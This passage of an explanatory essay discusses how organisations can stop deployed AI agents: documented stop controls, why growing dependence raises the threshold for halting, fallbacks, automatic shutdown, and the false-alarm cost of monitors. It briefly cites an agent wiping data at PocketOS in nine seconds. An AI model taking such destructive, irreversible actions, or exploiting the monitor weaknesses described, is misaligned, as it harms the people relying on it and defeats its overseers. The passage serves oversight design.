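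It can also be hard for users to know when to stop an agent. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions, and six gave only a summary of their reasoning. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users little or no chance to intervene before a task was finished.

The researchers based these figures on public information and did not test the agents, so a documented stop might not work, and some agents might have stops that aren't documented. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The products may also have changed in the year since. Even so, a customer who can't find the stop in the documentation is unlikely to find it during an emergency.

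There appears to be no independent count of how many organisations have rehearsed a shutdown, and the Index doesn't cover rehearsals. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a control can be documented even if the night staff can't use it. Regulators could fill the gap with little effort by asking deployers of high-risk systems when they last held a drill and how long it took to halt the system.

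### Why stopping gets harder as dependence grows

When the hospital first installs the scheduling agent, its booking clerks still know how to book appointments by hand. Two years later, most of them have left and the rest are out of practice. The hospital still has the authority and the switch, but shutting the agent down now would do more harm than it would have at the start.

Suppose that a faulty agent left running until morning would disrupt 50 operations. In the first month, halting it would disrupt two, because the clerks could take over. After two years, halting it would disrupt 20. If the duty manager wants to disrupt as few operations as possible, she should order a halt when:

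probability that the agent is faulty × operations a faulty agent would disrupt > operations the halt would disrupt

In the first month, she should stop the agent if the probability of a fault is above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. After two years, the threshold is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. A warning that suggests a 20% chance of a fault would justify a halt in the first month but not after two years, even though she judges it equally well both times.

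The calculation assumes that a halt prevents all the disruption from the fault and that every disrupted operation matters equally. A faulty agent may also do more damage as the hospital gives it more work, which would lower the threshold again. But managers who see a halt would cause immediate, certain trouble may well wait for better evidence, and by then much of the harm may have happened.

A fallback is a way to carry on the work without the system. If having one meant that a halt disrupted only five operations, the threshold would fall from 40% to 10%, and the manager should act on the same 20% warning. A fallback therefore limits the damage from a shutdown and also justifies shutting down earlier. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

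The simplest fallback is an earlier version of the same system, which helps if an update caused the fault but not if the supplier has withdrawn the whole service. A second supplier's agent could stop at the same time as the first if both depend on the same model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between models from different providers. A customer with that option could have switched during the 19 days in June when Anthropic's Fable was unavailable.

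A hospital also needs a fallback that doesn't use AI. It could print the next day's timetable every evening and have staff book by hand one morning a month so that their skills don't fade. Mitchell and colleagues recall what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Regular practice costs money even when nothing goes wrong, so a hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to cut it. If a shutdown drill included the manual handover, the hospital would at least find out about the cut before an emergency.

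### Automatic shutdown

No person could have stopped the PocketOS deletion in nine seconds, but software could have blocked it immediately. Automatic shutdown can also remove the time people spend deciding, usually the longest part of the delay. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself and then call a person. Software on some aircraft can already override the crew to prevent a dangerous manoeuvre.

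The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known warning about automatic controls. Flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. An automatic control depends on the information it receives, and people sometimes have information it lacks. For example, if a burst pipe floods two operating theatres, the hospital's scheduling agent should cancel many operations quickly. Monitoring software might treat the cancellations as a malfunction and halt the agent when the hospital most needed it, but a nurse who could see the flood would understand why the operations were being cancelled.

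False alarms are the other main drawback, and they can greatly outnumber correct ones even when the monitor is good. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and one in 1,000 goes badly wrong. A monitor with that detection rate would catch nine or ten of the ten bad tasks. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, or more than ten for each correct one.

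Having a person check each alarm for ten minutes would take the company about 18 hours a day, and approval fatigue would soon return. Stopping every flagged task automatically would interrupt 100 good ones, and for an agent that books surgery, those interruptions could do more harm than the faults.

A monitor's catch rate is a poor measure on its own. *ReplayRCA* (2026) offers a better test, in which AI supervisors watch other agents in a simulated office. Before each action that can't be undone, the supervisor must either let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, and it can intervene only once per task. The test counts it as an error to interrupt an agent that would have succeeded or to let an agent make a mistake. Companies that sell automatic shutdown should publish the rates of both errors.

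The choice between automatic and human control can also vary by action. A brief pause is worth automating when the action is irreversible and waiting does little harm. For example, software could hold any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed and let the furniture maker's other payments through. A long shutdown of a service that people depend on needs human judgement, because someone has to weigh what its users will lose. People should also approve the restart, when there is usually more time to think.

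Someone must also decide in advance what happens if no one answers an alarm. The escalator at Davis ran until a person intervened, so the harm continued while people hesitated. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches, by contrast, an unresolved alarm should lead to a pause. At the hospital, software could block further cancellations of emergency operations as soon as it raised an alarm, without affecting the agent's other bookings. If the duty manager slept through the call, patients would keep their places until she woke, and if a pipe really had burst, staff could cancel the operations by hand.
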